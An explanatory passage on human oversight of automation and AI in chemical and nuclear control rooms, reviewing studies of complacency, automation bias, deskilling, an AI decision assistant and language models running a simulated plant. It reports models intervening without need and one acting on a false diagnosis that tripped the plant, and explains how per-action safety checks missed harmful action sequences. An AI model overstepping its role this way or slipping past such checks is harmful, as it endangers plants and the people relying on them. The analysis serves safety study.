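She did not reject automation, and thought the plant should shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap. Otherwise, she thought operators should control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so operators' training should cover general ways of solving problems as well as procedures. The most successful automatic systems might need the largest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice on the job. At one plant she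 knew of, operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present, apparently to keep in practice.

### Vigilance

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied vigilance, the ability to keep paying attention to something that rarely changes. He had people watch a pointer move around a dial in equal steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour. Bainbridge concluded from such studies that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for much more than half an hour, so monitoring has to be done by an alarm system.

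However, an alarm system also needs watching, and nobody will watch it closely once it has worked for years. At Buncefield, the supervisors did not notice that the alarms had lost their only working source of information. Requiring operators to log readings is a traditional way to keep them attentive, but they can write down numbers without taking them in.

The half-hour limit is a rough guide. Mackworth's observers missed more double steps as time passed but still caught most of them. Few operators watch one pointer for a whole shift, and they usually struggle because they have too many things to watch.

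### Complacency

Complacency means checking an automatic system too rarely because it has worked well so far. Unlike a decline in vigilance, it can occur when the person is fully alert but busy with something else.

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how well 40 people supervised automation on a simple flight simulator that required no flying experience. In four half-hour sessions, the participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. The participants had to catch any malfunctions the system missed. The system caught a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, either 56% or 87.5%, and alternated between the two rates every ten minutes for others.

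Participants caught 82% of the malfunctions that the automated system missed when its reliability varied, but only 33% when its reliability was constant. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges, and they caught nearly all the malfunctions the system missed, whether its reliability varied or not. They could therefore see the malfunctions, but in the first experiment they had no reason to look away from their other tasks.

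The psychologist Neville Moray objected to the word "complacency" because it implies that people should have looked more often. Anyone with three tasks has to neglect two of them at any moment, and it makes sense to look least often at the one that seldom goes wrong. To test for complacency fairly, researchers would first have to work out how often an ideal observer would look. If even that observer would miss some failures, the remedy is to change the workload or the display, since telling operators to be more careful would not help.

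A more reliable AI can be safer overall even if its operator catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose one AI errs once in 100 decisions and its operator catches 82% of the errors. About one decision in 560 is then wrong and uncorrected. If a better AI errs once in 1,000 decisions but the operator catches only 33% of the errors, the figure is about one in 1,500. The tenfold improvement in the AI therefore reduces uncorrected errors by a factor of less than three. A risk assessment based on the operator still catching 82% would underestimate the uncorrected errors by a factor of almost four.

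### Automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the automatic system did not report it. In an error of commission, the person follows the system's wrong advice even though other evidence contradicts it.

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested 80 students on a basic flight simulator. Half of them had an aid that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. The aid was usually right, and the gauges, which the students could always see, were never wrong. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid facing the same events. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

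These results give a first idea of how much an operator's check depends on the system being checked. Students without an aid missed 3% of events, and those with one would have missed about 3% too if its silence had not influenced them. Instead they missed 41%, which falls between the 17% that THERP's equations would predict for moderate dependence and the 52% for high dependence. The 65% who followed wrong advice would fall between high and complete dependence. If an AI gave wrong advice once in 100 times and its operator followed 65% of that advice, an error would get through about once in 150 times. An independent check that missed 3% of errors would let one through once in 3,300 times.

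Adding a second person may not reduce errors much. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that pairs made errors of commission (following wrong advice) and errors of omission (missing a problem the automation didn't flag) about as often as people working alone. Training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, plausibly because a missing warning gives people nothing to doubt.

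An AI's explanations can make human supervision worse. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, right or wrong. An explanation helps the operator only if it points to something they can check, such as a second gauge.

The effort of disagreeing also affects how well people supervise automation. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions, and people with favourable attitudes to AI were worse at spotting errors than sceptics. The task was not hazardous, but extra work could plausibly have a similar effect in a control room. If accepting a recommendation takes one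 click and rejecting it requires a written reason, a busy operator has an incentive to accept.

People can also rely on automation too little. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made overall performance worse. The operators made the decisions themselves anyway, and checking the computer gave them more to do.

### Situation awareness

Situation awareness is knowing what is happening in the process, what it means and what is likely to happen next. People can lose it even when they are looking at the right display, because watching automation make a decision takes less thought than making the decision themselves.

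Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris examined this in 1995. Students made decisions in a simulated navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. The experiment compared five arrangements:

- the student decided alone;
- the system advised;
- the system acted if the student agreed;
- the system acted unless the student objected;
- the system acted alone.

The third put the student in the loop and the fourth put them on the loop. The system then failed, and everyone had to continue without it. According to MITRE, an American research organisation, students gave the highest share of correct responses under manual control and the lowest under full automation. Students who had understood the situation less well also took longer to decide after the failure.

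The result supports keeping people involved in decisions, but it does not show that asking for their approval is enough. A person can approve a recommendation without working through the reasons for it. The students in the experiment had only a few other things to do, but an operator at a busy console might approve the twentieth recommendation of the shift with much less thought.

### Skill

Loss of skill is harder to study in a laboratory because it develops over months or years. Some of the best recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared bowel examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI to highlight possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients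 before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

These were experienced doctors doing their normal work, and the change appeared within months. However, the study was observational, so simultaneous changes in patients, workloads or the choice of which examinations to do without AI could explain part of the drop. The doctors also kept examining patients throughout, whereas an operator whose plant runs automatically may get no comparable practice.

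Bainbridge worried that the automatic plants of her day depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. Most of those people have since retired. Their successors never had those skills, so a study that measures skill decline would miss the problem. A study would have to compare the successors with people who learned on a manually controlled plant.

### The lumberjack effect

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments to test whether more automation makes people worse at coping when the automation fails. Wickens and colleagues call this expected pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. They ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation. A system ranks higher if it does more of a given task, or if it goes beyond gathering and analysing information to choosing an action and carrying it out.

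The table gives the average rank correlation between the degree of automation and each result. A value of 1 would mean that the result always rose as automation increased, and −1 would mean that it always fell.

| Result | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
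| Workload as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit in normal running is the clearest result. The losses are smaller and less consistent, and the reduction in workload narrowly missed statistical significance. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the analysis used only the order of the conditions and treated non-significant differences as ties. The correlations therefore measure how consistently performance fell after a breakdown, but not by how much.

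The analysis also suggested that the risk rises sharply when automation moves from analysing information to choosing the action. In a control room, this would be the shift from an AI that explains an alarm to one that recommends closing a valve. Among the experiments that included this shift, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. But only two of them appear to have measured such performance, which is too few to support a general design rule.

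In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

### What happened with nuclear crews

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the prediction with licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale simulator. The crews used a computerised procedure system to test the plant's pressure relief system. In one condition they carried out the procedure by hand, and in three others the computer did progressively more of it. During the procedure, a valve failed to close.

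More automation did not make the crews significantly worse at handling the fault and did not reduce their workload. Their situation awareness increased with automation, the opposite of the prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning advise designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

This was a single experiment, but the same researchers had reanalysed older nuclear studies and reached a similar view. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe four of them:

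- In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when it ran into trouble. The researchers found 17 episodes in which operators had probably lost touch with the process. After experts had examined them, they concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent.
- In a 1998 study, experts had classified six scenarios by level of automation. The researchers tried to reproduce the classification from records of what the automatic equipment did. Depending on the formula, almost any ranking was possible.
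- In an experiment at a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient. They had no effect on situation awareness, workload or the handling of failures. Most of the participants seem to have been engineers, who worked alone and did not have to use the system.
- The fourth study appears to be the experiment they published in 2020.

The 1998 result is a problem for both sides. If experts can't agree on which of two real systems is more automated, a rule about the degree of automation is of little use to someone designing a control room, even if the rule holds in the laboratory.

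Wickens and colleagues made five criticisms of the 2020 experiment. The most important is that the automation, a procedure system, kept working when the valve failed. One would expect a working aid to help a crew deal with a broken valve, or at least not to hinder them. The lumberjack effect, by contrast, concerns what happens when the aid disappears or gives wrong advice.

They also questioned the measure of situation awareness, in which operators said how important various process measurements were. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not test whether better performance in normal running came with worse performance after a failure.

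The fourth criticism is that the experiment had only eight crews. In a simple comparison of two levels of automation, the average difference would have had to be about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the individual crews' differences to have an 80% chance of being statistically significant. Automation could therefore have slowed the crews considerably without the experiment detecting it.

Finally, operators reported more trouble staying in touch with the procedure as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues thought this deserved more weight. This effect was also statistically stronger than the gain in situation awareness, which was only just significant in the 2018 account. However, measured performance did not get significantly worse, and operators can feel out of touch with a procedure while still controlling the plant.

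Jamieson and Skraaning had already answered some of these points. They said that similar methods had detected expected effects in other experiments at the same laboratory, and that the awareness measure responded to differences between scenarios. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), they replied to all five criticisms and kept their sceptical conclusion. The debate then turned to how automation failure should be defined. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) uses three aviation safety events to challenge a narrow definition, which it says limits what the models can explain.

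The definition of automation failure matters in cases like Tank 912, where the alarms worked as designed but relied on a stuck gauge. If such cases count as automation failures, researchers need to test operators with faulty sensors and other plant faults as well as with broken software. If they don't, the lumberjack effect leaves out one of the most common ways automation misleads people. A broad definition only partly answers the criticism, however, because the procedure system in the nuclear experiment was not relying on faulty readings.

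Jamieson and Skraaning also listed six studies in realistic settings, including two of their own, and none showed a significant loss of situation awareness or of performance after a failure. The list is less persuasive than it looks, because several of the studies were very small and the scoring gives a zero to any study that finds no significant difference. The zeros could mean that automation did no harm, or that the studies had too few participants to detect the harm.

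### From students to operators

Trained operators should have an advantage over students because they know the process, have procedures to follow, and face consequences for mistakes. They may also learn where a system is unreliable, for example that a certain gauge sticks. Participants in most experiments can't learn when to be suspicious because the failures are inserted at random. This second advantage could be smaller with AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the performance of leading general-purpose AI systems as "jagged", meaning they do well on some hard tasks and fail on some that look easier. An operator can therefore infer less about where such a system will fail from watching it succeed at difficult work.

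A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, as summarised by Tan, found complacency and automation bias among experts as well as beginners. Aviation accident reports are consistent with this finding.

Laboratory tasks may understate some effects. In the 1993 experiment, the better system still missed two malfunctions in every 16, so participants encountered a failure every few minutes. A plant's automatic control may go years without a serious failure. People find a failure more easily when they expect it, and repeated tests in one session lead them to expect one. In the nuclear experiment, each crew also worked through several scenarios, so after the first stuck valve they had good reason to look for another.

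Nuclear crews are also a favourable case because they work in teams, follow detailed procedures and train regularly in simulators, much as Bainbridge recommended. If they cope well with automation, that is compatible with her argument that people who lack practice will have trouble. Results from licensed nuclear crews are weak evidence of how operators without that practice, such as those at Toledo, would supervise an AI.

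*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three tasks that a person overseeing an AI might have: taking over when it fails, detecting its errors, or working with it so well that the two outperform either alone. The dispute over nuclear crews is about whether more automation makes trained people worse at the first two. Before treating an operator's check of an AI as independent, a company would have to show that trained people detect nearly all of an automatic system's errors, and neither side claims that they do. The students' results can't establish how likely an operator at a particular plant is to miss an error, but they are a good reason not to assume that the probability is low.

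## Do AI assistants make control-room operators perform better?

An AI assistant offers a diagnosis and a recommended action but leaves the operator in charge. Researchers in Turin and Dublin, including Chidera Amazu, Joseph Mietkiewicz, Ammar Abbas and Maria Chiara Leva, tested one on a simulated chemical plant. People with the assistant reacted faster in the two easier scenarios, but their failure rate was not significantly lower in any scenario. The experiment did not test whether they would notice wrong advice.

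### From plant data to a recommendation

The simulated plant makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Nitrogen flowing into the methanol tank keeps up its pressure. If the nitrogen flow stops while the pump keeps drawing methanol out, the pressure falls, and air can enter the tank and form a flammable mixture.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, describe how the assistant arrives at its advice. The first component is a dynamic influence diagram, a network of possible faults, actions and outcomes linked by probabilities. Engineers build it from expert knowledge and the plant's physical equations. As readings arrive, the program updates the probability of each fault and calculates an expected utility for each action:

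Expected utility of an action = sum over all possible faults of (value of the action if that fault is present × probability of that fault given the readings)

The assistant recommends the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose, for illustration, that the readings make it 80% likely that the nitrogen supply has failed. Switching to the backup supply is worth 10 if it has failed and −2 if it hasn't, while waiting is worth −100 if it has failed and 0 if it hasn't. The expected utility is then 7.6 for switching and −80 for waiting, so the assistant recommends switching. But if a pressure sensor had stuck at a normal value, the assistant might calculate only a 1% chance of a supply failure. The expected utility would then be about −1.9 for switching and −1 for waiting, so the assistant would recommend waiting even as the tank lost pressure.

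Once the program has identified a fault, it shows the operator only the steps of the written procedure that apply. Some steps need an exact setting, such as how far to open a valve. A second component calculates this setting using reinforcement learning, which means it learns by trial and error, earning a higher reward the closer the measurements stay to their set values. Because it is hard to see how this component reaches its answer, the assistant shows the exact setting only if it falls within a range given by the influence diagram, and otherwise shows the range alone. This check can catch an implausible setting, but it offers little protection against a wrong diagnosis, because the diagnosis and the range come from the same diagram.

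The advice appears in a box on the same screen as the alarm list, sometimes before any alarm sounds. The operator clicks a button to acknowledge the advice and then adjusts the control by hand, so the operator is in the loop.

### Four groups and three scenarios

The experiment had 92 participants with an average age of 25, most of them master's students in chemical engineering. *Managing the unexpected* reports the results for four groups, each with one more form of support than the group before it.

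| Group | Alarms ranked by priority | Procedures | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Paper | No |
| 2 | Yes | Paper | No |
| 3 | Yes | On screen | No |
| 4 | Yes | On screen | Yes |

Only the comparison between groups 3 and 4 isolates the effect of the AI. According to Amazu, participants watched a five-minute video and then trained for 30 to 45 minutes. After that, they worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes each.

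In the first scenario, the tank's pressure controller failed and the participant had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to switch to a backup that started slowly and reduce the pump's power in the meantime. In the third, a temperature controller failed, which led to a flood of alarms. Only a field operator could repair the fault, so the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating until the 18 minutes were up.

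### Faster reactions, but no fewer failures

The analysis covered 87 participants, including 21 in each of groups 3 and 4. The table compares the group that had the AI assistant with the group that had the same screen but no assistant.

| Measure | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first control action | Shorter | Shorter | No significant difference |
| Time to recover the tank pressure | Shorter | Shorter | Does not apply |
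| Number of alarms | Fewer | Fewer | No significant difference |
| Severity of the consequences | No significant difference | Less severe | No significant difference |
| Failure rate | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

*Managing the unexpected* also reports better "overall performance" with the AI in the first two scenarios. But the researchers graded overall performance in those scenarios by recovery time, so this is not a separate improvement.

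Only one of nine comparisons of failure rates between neighbouring groups showed a significant difference. Ranking the alarms by priority, which doesn't require AI, reduced failures in the third scenario (p = 0.034). Even this result could be due to chance, because nine independent comparisons would have a 37% chance of producing at least one significant difference if none of the tools had any effect.

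The results also do not prove that the assistant cannot prevent failures. Almost everyone succeeded in the first scenario, which left little room for improvement. In the third, with 21 people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference only if the true failure rates differed by roughly 40 percentage points or more.

The researchers also estimated each group's chance of success with two statistical models, which disagree about the AI in the hardest scenario.

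| Estimated chance of success in scenario 3 | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

The logistic regression has a single coefficient for the group, so it treats the four groups as steps on a scale and favours a steady rise or fall. The Bayesian network doesn't have this constraint, but its estimates come from the same small groups. Neither ranking is strong enough evidence for a company to decide whether to buy an assistant.

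Abbas and colleagues plausibly suggest that the assistant helped less in the third scenario because its recommended setting kept rising and falling, and participants had trouble following it by hand while dealing with the alarms.

### Less effort, and perhaps less awareness

Abbas and colleagues also compared workload and situation awareness among 47 students with and without the assistant. Those who had it reported a lower workload but scored lower on situation awareness. Eye-tracking glasses showed that they looked more at the suggestion box than at the written procedures.

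The paper reports in its abstract and conclusion that awareness rose, but in its results and discussion that it fell. The detailed results are more reliable, although the sample is so small that a difference between group averages is weak evidence. Among people who had the assistant, those who followed its advice more closely tended to have better awareness. The advice may have helped them understand the plant, or people who already understood the plant may have found the advice easier to follow.

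Pupil measurements also suggested lower effort. In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) analysed 41 participants and found that pupils were 5% to 9% smaller with the assistant, a significant difference that they interpret as lower mental load. Pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly. The smaller pupils could mean either that the assistant had removed unnecessary searching or that participants had stopped thinking about the process.

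These papers all draw on the same experiment, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Abbas and colleagues do cite a separate 2012 study of 32 graduate students, in which a decision aid for nuclear operating procedures cut errors and decision time by 25% each.

### What people did with the advice

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, observed that several participants did not notice the AI's suggestion straight away. Some skipped crucial steps while using it and failed to solve the problem. Many preferred the ordinary on-screen procedures, and some turned to the assistant only when they had no time to read a procedure through.

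Other participants tried to follow both the procedure and the assistant, and stopped using the assistant when the two seemed to conflict. But the assistant's advice was a shortened version of the same procedure, and Amazu and colleagues attribute the conflict to a misunderstanding. An observer who saw only that these participants had rejected the AI's advice might have thought they were supervising it carefully.

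Participants' trust scores were also a poor guide to whether they followed the AI's advice. One participant relied on the written procedures instead of the AI and failed, but gave the AI a higher trust score than another who had used it and recovered faster. Abbas and colleagues suspect that the first participant thought the AI's advice would have worked.

Professional operators already know many of the procedures, so they may gain less from a reminder. They would also work with the assistant for years rather than an hour. If it was nearly always right, automation bias could make them check it less.

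### Predicting which operators will fail

An assistant could also monitor the operator and offer help, or alert a supervisor, when a failure looks likely. *Managing the unexpected* tested whether models could predict failures using only data that a control system can record without eye trackers or other wearable devices. The models used the scenario, the group and measures such as response time and the number of alarms and plant displays opened.

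The better model, the Bayesian network, classified 89.5% of runs correctly. About 72% of the runs succeeded, so a model that always predicted success would have been right that often. The network identified 78% of the failures, and 16% of its failure predictions were wrong.

The most informative measure was the number of alarms, followed by the scenario. But the researchers counted alarms over the whole run, including any that sounded after the participant had lost control. The result therefore shows that a completed failure can be recognised from the logs, but not how early an operator in trouble could be identified.

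Abbas and colleagues came closer to a live warning by using a hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state, such as "about to fail", from a sequence of observations. From second-by-second data, the model predicted failure in the alarm-flood scenario with a reported accuracy of 95.8%, in some runs well before the failure occurred. They identified which of the model's three states meant failure by comparing its output with the runs that had failed. A convincing test would apply the same model, unchanged, to new operators.

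In the prediction study, reaction time did not help either final model predict who would fail. Faster reactions were among the assistant's clearest benefits, but on this evidence they are a poor substitute for counting failures. Speed would matter more on a plant with little process safety time, such as HSE's petrol tank.

### A commercial assistant

In April 2026, Honeywell released Experion Operations Assistant for its own control systems. It combines historical and live plant data, and uses language models to warn operators of approaching problems. Chevron and TotalEnergies tried it before the release. According to Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026), it made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before the alarm would normally have occurred.

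This figure comes from a vendor. At HSE's tank, five more minutes would double the time the operator has between the alarm and the trip. But we can't tell from an average how many predictions came too late to be useful, and Automation World gives no figures for missed events, false warnings or the effect on outcomes.

False warnings could easily outnumber correct ones, because serious deviations are rare. Suppose one begins in 10 of every 10,000 hours of operation. An assistant that correctly warns of nine of them, and gives a false warning in only 1% of the other hours, would still give about 100 false warnings, so operators would soon have good reason to doubt it.

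Predictions are also hard to verify during a pilot. If an operator responds to a predicted alarm by changing a setting and no alarm follows, the change may have prevented the alarm or the prediction may have been wrong. Honeywell's customers could find out how often the assistant is right by first running it without showing operators its predictions. To learn whether its warnings improve safety, they would also have to compare how often upsets and shutdowns occur with and without them.

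### Better on average, but who catches the errors?

The Turin and Dublin experiment introduced faults in the plant but not in the assistant. Abbas and colleagues treated the assistant's recommended settings as optimal and measured any departure from them as the participant's error. This is a reasonable way to test whether people can follow good advice, but a participant who rightly ignored a bad recommendation would have scored badly.

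Better average performance cannot fill this gap. Suppose operators working alone fail in 200 of 1,000 upsets. The assistant gives correct advice in 950 of the 1,000, and with that advice operators fail 4% of the time. It gives wrong advice in the other 50. The table compares operators who reject all the wrong advice, and then do as well as they would alone, with operators who follow all of it and fail every time.

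| Upsets | Failures if operators reject wrong advice | Failures if operators follow wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| 950 with correct advice | 38 | 38 |
| 50 with wrong advice | 10 | 50 |
| All 1,000 | 48 | 88 |

Either way, the assistant cuts failures by more than half. A company might reasonably want it even if operators caught none of the assistant's errors, provided that the wrong advice did not lead to worse accidents. But the company could not then count the operators as a safeguard against the assistant, and the wrong advice would also cause 40 failures in upsets that operators would have handled on their own.

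To find out which column is more accurate, researchers have to test operators with wrong advice. They could run the same upset with correct advice, with wrong advice and with no assistant, and add runs in which the assistant misses a real fault. The wrong advice should be plausible, and another instrument should show that it is wrong. It should come without warning, after a long spell of good advice. If operators fail more often with wrong advice than with no assistant, the advice has misled them.

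The researchers would also need to report how often people reject correct advice. Someone who always ignores the assistant never follows wrong advice but also gets no benefit from correct advice.

Such an experiment would need more people than this one had. Even if each of the 21 participants in the AI group had rejected one wrong recommendation, the true rate of following wrong advice could be as high as 13%, with 95% confidence.

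## Can AI handle abnormal situations without an operator?

In a recent simulation, a language model handled every upset at a chemical plant without an operator, but so did a short set of fixed rules. Companies have let AI move valves in real plants for several years, but the AI does routine work, and the best-documented of these plants has kept its ordinary alarms and trips.

### A simulated plant and a short list of actions

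Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, tested language models that reason in intermediate steps before they answer. Alhazmi, who works for the Saudi chemical company SABIC, tested them on the Tennessee Eastman process, a computer simulation based on an industrial plant. Researchers have used this simulation since the 1990s to compare control methods. The simulated plant has 41 measurements and 12 valves or other controls, and it becomes unstable if nothing controls it. Interlocks shut the plant down if the reactor gets too hot, its pressure reaches 3,000 kilopascals, or any of three vessels gets too full or too empty.

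Alhazmi switched off two components of the published control design for this plant. The "composition trims" correct the mix of raw materials, and the "override loops" cut production as the plant approaches a limit. The remaining basic process control system could handle normal running but not every disturbance.

The language model, which has had no training on this plant, works above this system. A program runs it when an alarm sounds and otherwise every two hours, up to 12 times per run. The model gets a summary of what an operator might want to know instead of raw measurements: the active alarms, how far each measurement is from its limit, how soon it will reach that limit, which readings are inconsistent with each other, and what will probably happen if nobody acts. It can also test an action on a simulator first.

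The model then gives a diagnosis from a list of 12 and chooses one action. It can:

- change one of nine set values, within a fixed range;
- switch on the composition trims or the override loops;
- start one of four prepared procedures, such as a staged cut in production;
- do nothing;
- shut the plant down in an orderly way.

It cannot move a valve directly, and once it has switched on a protective component it cannot switch it off again.

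A separate program checks each proposal. It first applies fixed rules about the size and frequency of changes. If a proposal would change a set value or switch on a component, the program also simulates the next six hours with and without the action, and rejects the action if the plant trips only in the simulation with the action. The model may revise a rejected proposal once. An accepted action takes effect after three simulated minutes.

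*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same basic arrangement, in which a language model plans the recovery and an external check tests the plan before it reaches the plant. Limiting the model to a short list of actions prevents many slips, such as opening the neighbouring tank's valve, but not mistakes, because the model can still choose a permitted action for the wrong reason.

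### 39 episodes and three trips

Alhazmi used 13 scenarios. Five involved disturbances that basic control could handle, five would trip the plant under basic control, and three required a change in product grade that basic control could not deliver. Alhazmi ran each scenario three times, with different random measurement noise each time, for a total of 39 episodes of up to 48 simulated hours. An episode succeeded if the plant was still running within its limits at the end.

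| What ran above basic control | Successes out of 39 | Trips | Correct diagnosis at some point | Model cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 15 | | |
| The two switched-off components | 39 | 0 | | |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 39 | 0 | 85% | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 | 1 | 82% | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 2 | 77% | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 0 | 74% | $0.07 |

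The four model configurations ran 156 episodes, and three ended in a trip. In the first, the mix of raw materials changed while Sonnet-5 at low effort was running the plant at high production. The model wrongly diagnosed a sticking valve, switched on the override loops and kept correcting set values. Meanwhile, liquid built up in the stripper, the vessel that purifies the product, until the high-level interlock tripped. In the same episode at high effort, the model identified the real cause, switched on the composition trims and cut production in stages, and the plant kept running. This is only one pair of episodes, so it cannot show how much extra reasoning helps in general.

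GLM-5.2 alone caused the second trip. It was responding to a random disturbance that basic control would have handled. Reactor pressure was normal and nothing was near a limit, but GLM-5.2 diagnosed several faults at once, cut production, switched on both components and changed set values. Those changes drained the stripper to its low-level interlock.

In the third, GLM-5.2 first identified the right fault and the right component. It then switched its diagnosis to a partial loss of feed, which had not occurred. It adjusted set values to correct for this, and the stripper overfilled.

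The second trip was the most serious result of unnecessary intervention, which was common. The five scenarios that needed no intervention produced 60 episodes across the four configurations, and the model acted in 42 of them. The other 41 interventions did no serious harm. But real plants have many more harmless disturbances than dangerous ones. If an AI caused one trip in every 60 harmless disturbances, and a plant had 60 harmless disturbances for each dangerous one, the AI would cause as many trips as it could prevent. One trip is too few to establish the rate, and neither of the configurations with a perfect record caused any.

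### What kept the plant running

Alhazmi concludes that a general-purpose model can now do work that used to require an operator or protective logic engineered in advance. His comparisons better support a narrower conclusion.

Alhazmi gave the same summary, actions and checks to a simple rule table. It cut production when the pressure became critical, switched on the protective components when alarms persisted, and adjusted the matching set value when a level alarm sounded. The rules kept the plant within its limits as well as the best model did. All five dangerous scenarios had a prepared response, because he had chosen upsets that the two protective components could handle once switched on. He acknowledges that faults without a prepared response would be a harder test.

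Sonnet-5 at high effort was much better at diagnosis than the rule table, naming the true cause in all 15 dangerous episodes while the rule table did so in two. However, a diagnosis counted as correct if the model gave it at any point in the episode, and 12 random guesses from the list would hit a single correct answer in about 65% of episodes. Alhazmi reports that the models' final diagnoses were less accurate. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the lowest diagnostic score but a perfect safety record, so on this plant an AI could get the cause wrong and still take an adequate action. The two failures caused by false diagnoses of specific faults suggest that diagnosis would matter more where the wrong remedy is dangerous.

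Alhazmi reran the best configuration without the simulation check and then without any checks, and it still succeeded in all 39 episodes both times. This is good evidence that the checks were not compensating for poor decisions. However, the experiment hardly tested the checks, because the simulation check had never rejected a proposal from this configuration and the fixed rules had rejected only three. The weaker configurations had more rejections, up to 27 for GLM-5.2, but Alhazmi did not rerun those without checks.

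The checks also failed to stop the three trips. Each check covered a single action, and GLM-5.2 reached both of its trips through a series of actions that each passed. Alhazmi calls the checks an independent protection layer, but they would not qualify as one in a layer of protection analysis because the model tests possible actions on the same simulator that the checking program uses. That simulator has no information about which disturbance has hit the plant, so a wrong prediction can lead the model to choose a bad action and the checking program to approve it.

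### Easier than a real upset

The simulation contained no faulty sensors, so Alhazmi's results cannot show whether a language model would have detected the wrong level readings at Buncefield, Texas City and Toledo. The summary does flag readings that contradict each other, which might well have helped. The simulated interlocks also acted on the true state of the plant rather than on instrument readings, so they could not fail the way the switch on Tank 912 did.

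In the dangerous scenario that Alhazmi describes in most detail, the model had plenty of time because the pressure alarm activated it about three hours before the plant would have tripped. At HSE's petrol tank, it would have only five minutes between the alarm and the trip, and the delay before an action takes effect would take up three of them. The model must also wait at least 15 minutes between decisions, so it could make only one before the tank overflowed.

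Fifteen dangerous episodes without a failure are also too few to support a low failure probability. Even if the episodes had been independent, the true failure rate could be as high as 18%, with 95% confidence. The evidence is weaker than that because the episodes were five scenarios repeated with different noise. Safety analyses usually assume that an operator's response to an alarm fails one time in ten, and this evidence would not support assuming a rate that low for the AI.

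Alhazmi did not compare the models with human operators, and a trained crew with three hours to act might have switched on the same two components. He also counted an orderly shutdown as a failure, because shutdowns lose production and restarting a plant is dangerous. The Texas City accident supports his point about restarts. The study therefore measured how well AI keeps a plant running within limits, which differs somewhat from how well it prevents accidents. No model ordered a shutdown in any episode, including the three in which the plant tripped.

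The model's ability to handle a situation also depended on what engineers put in the summary. At first the summary listed the product grade and its set value but not the difference between them. In one scenario the model took no action in any of the three runs, and the grade ended up 13.6 percentage points off target. Once the summary included the difference, the model corrected the grade every time. The operators at Texas City had lacked a similar figure, the difference between inflow and outflow.

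AI was less successful on another simulated plant. In *OperAItor*, which simulates the production of acetone, 18 scenarios stopped the plant when no AI intervened. With agents built on three small language models, between five and eight scenarios stopped it. The agents saved between half and two thirds of the money that the stoppages would have cost. The two studies used different plants, faults and models, so the difference in results can't be attributed to any one of these, but adding a language model and a check evidently doesn't guarantee near-perfect results.

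### AI on real valves

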